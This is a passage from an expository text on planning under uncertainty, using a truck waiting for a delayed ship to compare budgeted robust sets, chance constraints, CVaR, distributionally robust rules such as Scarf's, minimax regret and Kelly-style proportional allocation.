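In the coin-toss case, about 50 legs are a full minute late on a typical day, far more than the 30 in the budget. The 30-minute margin is still enough on more than 99.9% of days because early legs offset late ones. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that a related set can likewise protect a plan almost perfectly without containing any outcome that could actually occur. The budget is therefore better understood as a way to calculate a margin than as a forecast of how many legs will be late.

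The saving grows with the number of legs. To keep the bound at 1%, Γ has to be about 3.03 × √*n*, which is 61% of the full-cover margin for 25 legs, 30% for 100 and 15% for 400. When there are nine legs or fewer, as for a haulier waiting for one ship, this Γ exceeds the number of legs, so the formula can't justify a margin shorter than full cover.

The other conditions matter just as much. Suppose each leg can be up to a minute late but never early, with an average delay of half a minute. The planner must first add 50 minutes to the schedule to cover the average delay over all 100 legs. Each leg's delay is within half a minute of its average, so a further 15 minutes gives the 1.1% bound, and the total margin is 65 minutes rather than 30. The bound can also fail if the legs aren't independent. If the weather makes all 100 legs a minute late or all of them a minute early, with equal chances,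 every leg is still symmetric and bounded, but a 30-minute margin is too short half the time.

When the conditions hold, the bound tends to be pessimistic. Ben-Tal and colleagues tested it on an investment problem with 199 risky assets and one safe one, allowing a 0.5% risk of falling short of the promised return. With full protection, all the money went into the safe asset and earned 5%. With a budget of about 46, the promised return was 10.1%, and in a million simulated years that portfolio fell short about one-fiftieth as often as allowed. They then cut the budget to about 30, which raised the promised return to nearly 14% and kept the simulated risk at 0.42%. Planners who can simulate their problem may therefore find the formula more useful as a starting point than as a final answer, but simulation requires a probability distribution, which worst-case planners hoped to avoid having to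 specify.

### Ship routes with time windows

On many routes, the vehicle must reach each stop within a set period, called a time window. Sungur and colleagues proposed an early worst-case model for such routes, but under its assumptions every trip takes its maximum time. In *The robust vehicle routing problem with time windows*, Agra, Christiansen and colleagues (2012) planned cargo ship routes with a delay budget instead, which allows at most Γ of each ship's sailings to take their full delay.

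The worst arrival can't be found just by adding up the largest delays, because a ship that arrives before a window opens has to wait, and the wait can absorb an earlier delay. Suppose a ship takes 10 hours to reach its first port, or 14 with a delay, and the port opens at hour 13. The next sailing takes 10 hours, or 13 with a delay. If only the first sailing is delayed, the ship reaches the second port at hour 24. If only the second is delayed, it arrives at hour 26, even though that delay is an hour shorter. If both are delayed, it arrives at hour 27. A second port that closes at hour 26 is acceptable with a budget of one delay but not under full cover.

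Agra and colleagues check a route stop by stop. For each stop, they calculate the earliest time by which the ship can be sure of arriving if none of the sailings so far has been delayed, then if one has, and so on up to the budget of Γ delays. They calculate each time from two times for the previous stop, one for the case where the latest sailing is delayed and one for the case where it isn't. This avoids listing all the combinations of delays, of which there were about 285 trillion for three ships and 20 cargoes with a budget of two. One of their methods adds a combination to the model only when a trial plan fails under it, and it needed between 3 and 23 combinations on average.

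Agra and colleagues tested the approach on invented cargoes and fleets, using real distances between 56 ports. Guarding against one delayed sailing per ship raised travel costs by 0.7% to 0.9% on average, compared with 2.4% to 3.0% for full cover. Guarding against more delays saved much less. When seven ships shared 30 cargoes, each ship had only about four to collect, so guarding against four delays per ship cost almost as much as full cover. They suggest using full cover when a planner wants a high level of protection, because it costs about the same and is easier to solve.

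These percentages leave out the cost of waiting, which their model sets to zero. The probability formula doesn't support a budget of one either, because its bound for a ship making eight sailings is 94%, too high to be reassuring. The justification for such a small budget is the planner's own judgment that two long delays on one ship's route are unlikely enough to ignore.

*A Robust Optimization Approach for Scheduling with Uncertain Start-Time Dependent Costs* (Rodríguez-Ballesteros, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2026) applies a budget to costs instead of delays, so at most Γ costs can rise to their upper limits. A planner fixes the order of jobs on one machine, learns what each job would cost at each possible start time, and then sets the start times without changing the order. Aircraft queuing for a runway are similar, since their order is fixed but their departure times can shift. In the experiments,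 allowing for uncertain costs when choosing the order worked better than ignoring them until later. The problem is NP-hard even when the costs are known, so the worst-case version is also hard.

Rodríguez-Ballesteros and colleagues also point out that a budget which counts each cost separately can't represent one event that makes every job more expensive at a particular hour. They suggest treating it as a single item in the budget. A shipping planner could do the same with a storm that delays every vessel in a region. This would account for some of the dependence that the probability formula leaves out.

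### Choosing which arrivals to guard against

Worst-case planners don't need a probability for each arrival, but they have to decide which arrivals belong in the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that the range of an unknown quantity is much easier to state than its whole distribution. This is true of some quantities, but a ship's delay has no obvious maximum. If the haulier guards against a delay of three days instead of one hour, the minimax margin grows from 48 minutes to 57.6 hours. A haulier who leaves out the three-day delay has presumably judged its probability too low to justify planning for it.

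This judgement is still needed when there are past records. Suppose the haulier has logged 12 arrivals and uses the longest delay among them as the limit. If conditions stay the same and no two delays are equal, the next delay is as likely as any of the 12 logged delays to be the longest of the 13. The next ship therefore has a 1 in 13 chance, about 8%, of exceeding the limit. A full-cover plan based on those records would be late about as often as a plan that aimed to cover 92% of delays.

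Setting a budget makes the planner's judgement explicit. For a route of 100 legs, a planner who accepts a 5% chance of lateness can set the budget, Γ, at 24.5. A 1% chance requires 30.3, and a one-in-a-million chance requires 52.6. Agra and colleagues choose small budgets because they think it improbable that a ship will be delayed on every sailing, and they suggest larger budgets for ships more prone to delay.

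Worst-case planners need less information than stochastic planners because they only have to decide which delays to plan for. But the longest of those delays determines the margin, however rare it is, and a slightly longer one has no effect. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that worst-case decisions can be too conservative to be practical in fields with reliable probabilities, such as communications, weather forecasting and mass production.

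The choice of set is easiest to defend when something other than probability fixes the limit. If the haulier's contract cancels the collection whenever the ship is more than an hour late, longer delays don't affect the booking, so 60 minutes is the right limit however often they happen.

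## Positions between the average and the worst case

Few contracts set a clear maximum delay. A haulier usually has some records of past arrivals, which are useful but too sparse to trust completely. Operations researchers have developed several approaches for this situation, including chance constraints, conditional value-at-risk, distributionally robust planning and minimax regret.

### Limiting the chance of being late

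A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of being late be no higher than a chosen level, α. The margin must satisfy

P(*d* > *m*) ≤ α,

and the planner chooses the margin with the lowest average cost among those that do. If the critical ratio is already 1 − α or more, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise it lengthens the margin to the shortest one that covers a share 1 − α of delays.

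With a 5% chance of a late ship, every margin shorter than 60 minutes has a 5% chance of being too short. Under a 5% limit on that chance, all of these margins are allowed, and the haulier chooses no margin, at an average cost of 12. Under a 4% limit, the haulier must choose a margin of 60 minutes, at an average cost of 57. The same jump occurs if the limit stays at 5% and the haulier revises *p* from 5% to 5.1%.

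The main objection to a chance constraint is that it treats all late arrivals alike, however long the delay. Under the 4% limit, a margin of 59 minutes is as unacceptable as no margin, although a late ship costs 4 in the first case and 240 in the second. Jaillet, Qi and Sim (2015), in *Routing Optimization under Uncertainty*, compare a route that has a 1.1% chance of a 10-minute delay with one that has a 1% chance of a 10-hour delay. A planner who looks only at the probability of lateness would choose the second route. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, makes the same objection and adds that the probability of lateness can change abruptly as the plan changes, which makes it awkward to optimise. For the truck, that probability stays at 5% until the margin reaches 60 minutes and then drops to zero.

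Jaillet and colleagues propose an index that takes account of both the frequency and the length of delays. When the planner knows the distribution, the index for a deadline *m* minutes after the scheduled time is the smallest number of minutes, *r*, for which

*r* × ln E[exp(*d*/*r*)] ≤ *m*,

where E means the average over all scenarios. The exponential gives long delays extra weight. If a plan has an index of *r*, the chance of missing the deadline by θ minutes or more is at most exp(−θ/*r*). The truck's index is 10.2 with a 30-minute margin, 5.0 with 45 minutes and zero with 60, so it gives credit for partial protection.

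A plain chance constraint is still reasonable when the length of the delay doesn't matter. If the truck has to catch the last ferry, missing it by a minute is as bad as missing it by an hour.

### Time margins between robots

Planning software for warehouse robots, for example, gives each robot a path and fixes the order in which robots pass through shared locations, but the robots don't keep exactly to schedule. If one reaches a location before the previous robot has left, they may collide. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2025) requires each pair to pass in the right order with at least a chosen probability, and converts that probability into a gap between their scheduled times.

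1. Each move takes its planned time plus a random error. In one version of the model, the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Suppose the first robot makes *a* moves before it clears the location and the second makes *b* moves before it arrives. The error in the gap between them then has a standard deviation of σ√(*a* + *b*).
3. The planned gap must therefore be at least *z* × σ√(*a* + *b*), where *z* is 1.645 for a required probability of 95% and 2.326 for 99%.

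If σ is 0.05 seconds and each robot makes 20 moves, the gap is 0.52 seconds for 95% and 0.74 seconds for 99%. At full speed, a robot takes half a second per move.

Yan and colleagues also consider errors with a fixed limit, and for these they make the gap large enough to cover the worst case. If each move can be up to 0.1 seconds early or late, 40 moves require a gap of 4 seconds. If every error within that range were equally likely, a gap of about 0.6 seconds would be enough 95% of the time, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

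In simulations of a warehouse with 100 robots and normally distributed errors, robots under a 95% requirement passed in the wrong order at about 0.7% of crossings, well below the permitted 5%. They averaged slightly over 1 metre per second. Under an older method, in which a robot waits for confirmation that the previous one has gone, they averaged 0.95 metres per second and never passed in the wrong order.

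The requirement applies to each crossing separately. If 100 crossings each had an independent 95% chance of going right, the chance of all 100 going right would be 0.6%. Rockafellar discusses replacing the separate requirements with a single one for the whole plan. For 100 independent crossings to have a 95% chance of all going right, each would need a chance of about 99.95%, which would double the gap in the example from 0.52 to 1.04 seconds.

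The calculation also depends on the kind of delay. Yan and colleagues leave out errors that affect several robots together. They also leave out rare, severe delays such as breakdowns, which they would handle by changing the robots' paths or tasks.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share *t* of outcomes. If *t* is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. As *t* shrinks, CVaR approaches the largest possible cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to minimise CVaR for investment portfolios.

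For any margin below 48 minutes, a late ship costs the haulier more than a punctual one. The worst 20% of voyages therefore consists of all the late ones, which make up 5% of the total, and enough punctual ones to supply the other 15%. A quarter of this group is late, compared with a twentieth of all voyages. For any *t* of at least *p*, the late share of the group is *p*/*t*, so

CVaR = (*p*/*t*) × 4 × (60 − *m*) + (1 − *p*/*t*) × *m*.

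This is the formula for the average cost with *p* replaced by *p*/*t*. An extra minute of margin saves 4 × *p*/*t* and adds 1 − *p*/*t*, so it is worthwhile if

4 × *p*/*t* > 1 − *p*/*t*, or *t* < 5*p*.

At *p* = 5%, the threshold is 25%. If *t* is higher, the best margin is zero. If *t* is lower, each extra minute of margin lowers CVaR until the margin reaches 48. Beyond that, a punctual ship costs more than a late one. Because 95% of ships are punctual, they make up the entire worst share, so CVaR equals *m* and rises with it. The best margin therefore jumps from 0 to 48 as *t* falls below 25%, and the average cost rises from 12 to 48. At exactly 25%, all margins from 0 to 48 are equally good.

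The calculation counts only some of the punctual voyages, although they all belong to one scenario. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) define CVaR exactly for such cases by splitting a scenario's probability when only part of it fits into the worst share. They also prove that CVaR equals the largest cost when the share is small enough. For the truck with a margin below 48 minutes, this happens when *t* is 5% or less.

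CVaR became popular partly because it is easy to compute. It is the minimum, over all numbers *c*, of

*c* + E[max(C − *c*, 0)] / *t*,

where C is the cost of the plan. With no margin and *t* = 10%, the minimum is at *c* = 0 and equals 12/0.1 = 120, the average cost of a group of voyages of which half are late. An optimiser can choose *c* and the plan together, often by linear programming. Value-at-risk, an older measure, gives only the cost at which the worst share begins. In this case it is zero, because more than 90% of voyages cost nothing, so it gives no warning of the bill of 240.

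Some planners add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost instead. Rockafellar argues against this because the resulting measure isn't coherent, meaning it can break basic rules of consistency. Suppose one booking costs 48 only if the ship is late, while another costs 48 every time. A planner who adds five standard deviations to the average scores the first at 54.7 and the second at 48, and so chooses the second even though it is never cheaper. Under CVaR, the first booking never scores worse than the second.

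The main objection to CVaR is that it relies on the probabilities of rare, costly outcomes, which are usually the hardest to estimate. With *t* = 20%, the haulier allows 48 minutes if *p* is 5% but nothing if *p* is 3.9%. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) also note in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that CVaR can be sensitive to errors in the distribution.

### Allowing for a wrong distribution

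A distributionally robust plan deals with such errors directly. The planner lists all the distributions that might be true, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the margin whose average cost is lowest under the worst of them:

minimise over *m* the largest value of E[C(*m*, *d*)] for any distribution in the set.

This is the expected-cost plan if the set contains only one distribution, and the minimax plan if the set contains every distribution on the delays considered. The haulier might decide only that *p* is between 2% and 10%. For margins below 48 minutes, the worst value is then 10%, which is under 20%, so the best margin is zero. If the range were 2% to 30%, the best margin would be 48 minutes.

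CVaR is a plan of this kind. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that a family of risk measures can be rewritten as the worst average over some set of distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each scenario by at most 1/*t*. At *t* = 25%, the probability of a late ship can rise from 5% to 20%, which is why the truck's margin changes there.

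### Scarf's rule

Herbert Scarf studied a planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958). For an arrival with mean delay μ and standard deviation σ, Scarf's rule gives

*m* = μ + (σ/2) × (√(*l*/*e*) − √(*e*/*l*)).

The derivation has four steps.

1. Write the cost as half of (*e* + *l*) × |*d* − *m*| minus half of (*l* − *e*) × (*m* − *d*). If the ship is early relative to the margin, this comes to *e* per minute, and if it is late, *l* per minute.
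2. Take the average. The second part depends only on the mean delay, so uncertainty about the shape of the distribution affects only the average of |*d* − *m*|.
3. The average of a positive quantity is never more than the square root of the average of its square. The average of |*d* − *m*| is therefore at most √(σ² + (*m* − μ)²). A distribution with two possible delays, equally far from *m* on either side, reaches this limit.
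4. Substitute the limit into the average cost and find the lowest point of the resulting curve. There, (*m* − μ)/√(σ² + (*m* − μ)²) equals (*l* − *e*)/(*l* + *e*), and solving for *m* gives the rule.

Suppose a ship's delay has a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. At the truck's prices, the square roots are 2 and 1/2, so the margin is 30 + 5 × 1.5 = 37.5 minutes. If the haulier knew the delay was normally distributed, the best margin would be slightly longer, at the 80th percentile of 38.4 minutes. Using 37.5 minutes when the delay is normal raises the average cost by about 0.4%.

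This happens because the worst distribution for a given margin must keep the same mean and standard deviation, so any very long delays have to be balanced by shorter ones. At a margin of 37.5 minutes, the worst distribution delays the ship by 25 minutes with probability 80% and by 50 minutes with probability 20%. The average cost is then 20, the highest possible for that mean and standard deviation.

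The rule becomes more cautious when lateness is very expensive. The margins below are in minutes, for the same mean and standard deviation.

| Late cost ÷ early cost | Scarf's rule | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| 9 | 43.3 | 42.8 |
| 19 | 50.6 | 46.4 |
| 99 | 79.2 | 53.3 |

Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, report that Scarf found close agreement with a normal approximation for critical ratios from 5% to 95%. They also discuss the main objection, that the worst distribution is unrealistic. Hardly any ship is always exactly 25 or 50 minutes late, and a plan designed for such a ship might do badly in more ordinary conditions.

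Das and colleagues reply that the margin matters more than the distribution used to derive it. The same margin is best for a continuous distribution in which extreme delays are common enough to make the variance infinite. In experiments, they mixed a small amount of a distribution with frequent extreme values into an ordinary one. Distributionally robust orders then did better at high critical ratios than orders based on the ordinary distribution alone.

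The rule has to be modified for the truck because its ship is never early. Das and colleagues show that when negative values are impossible, the best choice is zero if the critical ratio is below σ²/(μ² + σ²). The ship's mean delay is 3 minutes and its variance is 171, so the threshold is 171/180, or 95%. The truck's critical ratio is only 80%, so its margin should be zero. The unmodified formula would have given 12.8 minutes because it also allows for distributions in which the ship can arrive early. With no margin, the average cost is 12 under every distribution with a mean delay of 3 minutes.

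### Sets built around past records

Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so Scarf's set always includes some that a planner with plenty of data could rule out. A newer approach starts from the distribution in the records and includes only distributions close to it. The usual measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. In symbols,

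W(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|,

where X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, and the minimum is over every way of pairing them. Changing the chance of a late ship from 5% to 10% means moving 5% of the probability by 60 minutes, so the distance is 3 minutes. A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the records, called the radius.

Suppose the haulier's records show 5% of ships an hour late, and the set allows any delay from 0 to 60 minutes. A radius of 9 minutes can raise the chance of a late ship to 20%, so the best margin is zero for a smaller radius and 48 minutes for a larger one. But if the set has no upper limit on delay, the best margin is zero for every radius. The worst distribution then moves a tiny probability to an enormous delay, which adds almost 4 to the average cost for each minute of the radius. This increase is the same for every margin,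 so it doesn't change which one is best.

Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints*, combine the two approaches by considering only distributions that have the required mean and variance and are close to the records, as measured by squared distances. They applied this method to monthly sales of Tesla cars in the United States, with a lost sale costing about twice as much as an unsold car. As they increased the allowed distance from the records, the order approached the one given by Scarf's rule, about 12,930 cars.

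Critics say distributionally robust plans are too conservative, and Gotoh and colleagues add that planners have little guidance on which kind of set of distributions to use. Planners often choose a radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, but that doesn't mean the plan will perform well.

Gotoh and colleagues suggest comparing each plan's average cost with its sensitivity, the rate at which the worst average cost rises as the set begins to grow. If the truck's delays can't exceed 60 minutes, a plan with no margin has an average cost of 12 and a sensitivity of 4 per minute of radius. With a 24-minute margin, the figures are 30 and 2, and with a 48-minute margin, they are 48 and zero. The haulier can then decide whether the extra protection is worth the higher average cost. If it isn't, changing the system may be better. In their stock-ordering example,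 contracts that allow returns improve the trade-off.

### Minimising regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. Regret is the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan for that scenario would have cost:

R(*m*, *d*) = C(*m*, *d*) − the lowest possible cost when the delay is *d*.

A minimax-regret plan makes the largest regret as small as possible. Like minimax, it uses no probabilities.

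For the truck, the lowest possible cost is zero in both scenarios, because the haulier could have matched the margin to the delay. Regret therefore equals cost, so the best margin is again 48 minutes, with a largest regret of 48.

Minimax and minimax regret can give different margins when some of the cost is unavoidable. Suppose a late ship also spoils cargo worth 60, whatever the margin. The minimax margin is now the point where *m* equals 60 + 4 × (60 − *m*), which is 60 minutes. The spoiled cargo also adds 60 to the lowest possible cost of a late ship, so it cancels out of the regret, and the minimax-regret margin stays at 48 minutes. The expected-cost plan doesn't change either, but the CVaR plan can, because a late ship is now the costlier outcome for every margin below 60 minutes. With *t* below 25%, the CVaR margin is 60 minutes instead of 48.

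A similar difference arises for the newspaper seller, whose profit depends directly on demand and is lowest on days with few customers. In *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025) give the best order for a seller who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand and applies CVaR to profit. With a mean of 30, a standard deviation of 10 and a critical ratio of 80%, Scarf's rule gives 37.5 copies, but averaging over the worst half of outcomes reduces the order to about 28. Li and colleagues also find that under some other risk measures, including mixtures of CVaR and the average, a more cautious seller may order more if unsold copies cost little. A planner using these methods therefore needs to decide whether to measure total profit or only the cost of a wrong margin.

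The usual objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the plan. Suppose an insurer offers to take over the collection, charging the haulier 200 if the ship is on time and paying the haulier 60 if it is late. The offer's largest regret is 200, so the haulier rejects it. But the best result for a late ship is now a gain of 60, which adds 60 to every margin's regret in that scenario. The rejected contract therefore moves the best margin under minimax regret from 48 to 60 minutes, while the minimax plan remains at 48.

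### What the planner must know

The table compares the four approaches for the truck, using *p* = 5% wherever a probability is needed.

| Approach | What the planner must know | What the plan protects | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | The probability of exceeding each margin | How often the truck is on time | 0 with a 5% limit, 60 with a 4% limit |
| CVaR | The distribution, especially of costly delays | The average cost of the worst outcomes | 0 if *t* is above 25%, 48 if it is below |
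| Distributionally robust | A set of possible distributions | The average cost if the estimate is wrong | 0 under Scarf's rule for a ship that is never early |
| Minimax regret | The possible delays, without probabilities | The gap between the plan and the best choice in hindsight | 48 |

Two people planning the same journey may need different approaches if one knows more about travel times. Qi (2014), in *Mitigating Risk and Ambiguity in Service Systems*, contrasts a local resident, who knows how travel times vary, with a tourist, who doesn't. The resident may be able to estimate how often the journey takes over an hour and set a chance constraint. A tourist who has only an average and a rough idea of the spread can use Scarf's rule, and one who knows only the shortest and longest times can minimise the largest regret.

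Two hauliers with the same records can have good reason to choose different margins, because even better information wouldn't determine what each should protect. One whose customer cancels after three late collections in a year needs to control how often the truck is late, even if the delays are short. Another with little cash may care more about the size of the largest bills, which makes CVaR more suitable.

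## When the margin should be proportional to probability

An expected-cost plan weights the cost of each scenario by its probability. The margin depends on how those costs change with each extra minute, so it is generally not proportional to probability. If full protection for the truck is a margin of 60 minutes, the right margin for a scenario with a 5% probability is generally not 5% of that, or 3 minutes.

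The margin should be proportional to probability in two main cases. If one margin has to serve every scenario, proportionality requires the cost to grow with the square of the gap between the margin and the delay. If the planner divides a fixed budget among separate preparations, one for each scenario, proportionality requires the payoff from each preparation to grow with the logarithm of its share of the budget.

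### One margin for every scenario

With the truck's costs, the average cost of a margin between 0 and 60 minutes is

(1 − *p*) × *m* + 4*p* × (60 − *m*) = 240*p* + (1 − 5*p*) × *m*.

This is a straight line in *m*, so its lowest point is at one end. The slope turns from upward to downward at *p* = 20%, which is why the best margin jumps there from zero to 60 minutes. For other prices the slope is *e* − *p*(*e* + *l*), so the threshold is

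*p* = *e* / (*e* + *l*),

which is one minus the critical ratio. Below the threshold, a higher probability doesn't lengthen the margin at all.

Now suppose the cost is the square of the gap, (*m* − *d*)², whether the truck is early or late. A 10-minute gap costs 100 and an hour's gap costs 3,600. This might suit a driver who can easily absorb a short wait but would miss the next job after a long one. The average cost is

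(1 − *p*) × *m*² + *p* × (60 − *m*)².

One more minute of margin changes this at the rate 2(1 − *p*)*m* − 2*p*(60 − *m*), which simplifies to 2*m* − 120*p*. The best margin is where the rate is zero, at

*m* = 60*p*.

The margin is 3 minutes at a 5% probability and 6 minutes at 10%, so it is exactly proportional to the probability. The 3-minute margin was worse than no margin under linear costs, but here it lowers the average cost from 180 to 171. With several possible delays, the same calculation gives the mean delay, *m* = Σ pᵢdᵢ. A 5% chance of an hour's delay would add 3 minutes to the margin, and a 1% chance of a four-hour delay would add 2.4 minutes.

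The minimax margin under squared costs is the point where *m*² equals (60 − *m*)². That is 30 minutes, whatever *p* is.

### Other cost curves

For two scenarios, there is a simple test of whether a cost curve leads to proportionality. Let A(*m*) be the cost of one more minute of margin if the ship is on time, and S(*m*) the saving from that minute if it is late. At the best margin, (1 − *p*) × A(*m*) equals *p* × S(*m*). The solution is *m* = 60*p* for every *p* only if

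A(*m*) / S(*m*) = *m* / (60 − *m*).

Squared costs pass, because A is 2*m* and S is 2(60 − *m*). The truck's linear costs fail, because their ratio is always 1/4.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a more general result, which Savage proved in 1971. Apart from a constant multiplier, squared error is the only loss that depends on the gap alone and always makes the mean the best choice. Some losses that also depend on the actual values do this too. Statisticians call all the losses with this property Bregman losses, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) pairs them with the mean just as it pairs piecewise linear losses with quantiles.

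Under one Bregman loss, the haulier's cost is still 1 for each minute of waiting if the ship is on time. If the ship is an hour late, the cost is 60 × ln(60/*m*) − 60 + *m*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Another minute of margin then saves 60/*m* − 1, so the first minutes save a lot and the last save almost nothing. At a margin of 3 minutes the saving is 19, which balances the 19-to-1 odds against a late ship. Proportionality therefore doesn't require earliness and lateness to cost the same, but the cost of lateness must have this shape.

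Raising the gap to a power *k* other than 2 gives

*m* / (60 − *m*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/(*k* − 1)), for *k* above 1.

As *k* falls towards 1, the margin moves towards either zero or its maximum. As *k* grows, it moves towards 30 minutes, because the largest gap increasingly dominates the average.

Planners can also keep squared costs but weight lateness more heavily than earliness. If the weights are *e* and *l*, the best margin is

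*m* = 60 × *pl* / (*pl* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

Gneiting calls this kind of solution an expectile, a term from Newey and Powell. With the truck's weights of 1 and 4, the margin is 10.4 minutes at a probability of 5% and 18.5 minutes at 10%, so doubling the probability doesn't quite double the margin. The table gives the best margins in minutes for several cost curves.

| Cost of the gap | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 25% | Minimax |
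|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, late minutes cost 4 times as much | 0 | 0 | 60 | 48 |
| Squared | 3 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Squared, lateness weighted 4 times | 10.4 | 18.5 | 34.3 | 40 |
| Cubed | 11.2 | 15 | 22 | 30 |

A planner who takes a forecast from someone else can easily use the wrong row. A port that reports an expected delay of 3 minutes has given the best margin for squared costs. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price to show how much the choice of loss matters. One forecaster knew the process and always reported the true mean, while a pessimist reported 0.05 every day. The first forecaster had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss will apply, or asking them for a specific quantity such as the mean or a quantile.

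### Dividing a budget among scenarios

The truck has only one departure time, but some planners can prepare for each scenario separately. Suppose a ship will arrive on Monday with probability 90% or on Tuesday with probability 10%. The port can afford 100 dockers and must decide in advance how many to hire for each day. Those hired for the wrong day have nothing to do. Let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers hired for Monday and Tuesday, and let B be the budget of 100 dockers.

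At the best split, the port can't gain by moving a docker from one day to the other. If both days have some dockers, this means that

p₁ × g(m₁) = p₂ × g(m₂),

where g(*m*) is the benefit of one more docker when *m* are already there.

If the payoff is the logarithm of the number of dockers, each extra docker adds about 1/*m*. The condition becomes p₁/m₁ = p₂/m₂, so the numbers are in the same ratio as the probabilities. Because they add up to B,

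mᵢ = pᵢB,

which means 90 dockers on Monday and 10 on Tuesday.

If unloading takes 100 hours of work, *m* dockers finish in 100/*m* hours, and one more docker saves about 100/*m*² hours. The expected saving from one more docker should be the same on both days, so p₁/m₁² must equal p₂/m₂², and the number of dockers on each day is proportional to √pᵢ. Monday is nine times as probable as Tuesday, so it gets three times as many dockers, 75 against 25.

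The loss might instead fall exponentially. Suppose the ship has a connection to make, and the chance of missing it is exp(−*km*). One more docker reduces that chance by about *k* × exp(−*km*), and taking logarithms of both sides of the condition gives

m₁ − m₂ = ln(p₁/p₂) / *k*.

With a decay rate *k* of 0.05, the difference is 20 × ln 9, or about 44 dockers, and the split is about 72 to 28. If the port had only 40 dockers, all of them would work on Monday.

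Finally, the ship might stay for a fixed time while each docker unloads the same amount of cargo, so the benefit is linear in the number of dockers. A docker on Monday is then always worth nine times as much, on average, as one on Tuesday, so all 100 should work on Monday.

| Effect of *m* dockers | Rule for the expected-cost plan | Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff grows as ln *m* | Proportional to pᵢ | 90 and 10 |
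| Loss falls as 1/*m* | Proportional to √pᵢ | 75 and 25 |
| Loss falls as exp(−0.05*m*) | Logarithm of pᵢ, with a cut-off | 72 and 28 |
| Benefit is linear in *m* | Everything on the most probable day | 100 and 0 |

A worst-case planner whose loss falls as 1/*m* would hire 50 dockers for each day, because any other split would slow unloading on one of the days.

Among these payoffs, only the logarithm makes the proportional split best for every budget and every set of probabilities. If mᵢ = pᵢB is the best split, *m* × g(*m*) must be the same on both days. For this to hold for all budgets and probabilities, *m* × g(*m*) must be constant, so each extra unit must be worth a constant divided by *m*, and these gains add up to a logarithm.

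### Kelly's gambler

The proportional rule comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which follows a gambler who divides all available money among the possible results of a race and stakes the winnings on the next one. The odds are the amount that the bookmaker returns for each unit staked. If the gambler puts a share bᵢ on result *i* at odds oᵢ, the capital is multiplied by bᵢoᵢ whenever that result occurs. Over many races, the average growth in the logarithm of the capital approaches

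Σ pᵢ ln(bᵢoᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln bᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln oᵢ.

Only the first sum depends on how the gambler divides the money, and it is largest when bᵢ = pᵢ.

Suppose a race has two possible results, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a winning bet on either returns double the stake. Betting everything on the likely result gives the highest average capital after any number of races, but one loss wipes the gambler out, and the chance of lasting 50 races is about 0.5%. Betting 90% of the capital on the likely result and 10% on the other multiplies the capital by 1.8 when the likely result occurs and by 0.2 when it doesn't, so it grows by about 44% a race in the long run. An even split leaves the capital unchanged.

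Kelly uses the logarithm because the results of successive bets multiply, so their logarithms add and the law of large numbers applies to the total. He doesn't assume that the gambler values money logarithmically. He proves that in an endless game, the proportional gambler will almost surely get ahead of anyone using a different fixed split, and stay ahead. If the game ends after a set number of bets, the best split depends on how the gambler compares being rich with being broke. A gambler who can stake one dollar a week but can't reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

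The port is more like Kelly's gambler who can bet one dollar each week but can't reinvest his winnings. A slow unloading this week doesn't shrink next week's budget for dockers in proportion, so Kelly's argument for proportional betting doesn't justify dividing the dockers 90 to 10.

### Seeds and the start of the season

Plants do have to reinvest, since each year's seeds come from the previous year's plants. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes close parallels between Kelly's gambler and plants that spread the risk of a bad year. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) applies this reasoning to uncertainty about when good growing conditions will arrive.

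In their simplest model, good conditions arrive early with probability *r* and late otherwise. A seed that germinates early dies if they arrive late, but produces *c* times as many seeds as a late germinator if they arrive early. Late germinators survive in both kinds of year. The highest average yield in a single year comes from all seeds germinating early if *r* is above 1/*c*, and all germinating late if it is below. This is the truck's all-or-nothing rule again. But a plant whose seeds all germinate early leaves no descendants after the first late year. If every seed germinates in its first year, the share of early seeds that maximises long-run growth is

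(*cr* − 1) / (*c* − 1), or zero if *r* is below 1/*c*.

With *c* = 3, this is 70% when *r* is 80% and 85% when *r* is 90%. With *c* = 100 and *r* = 90%, it is 89.9%, so the proportional rule is nearly exact when early germination is very rewarding.

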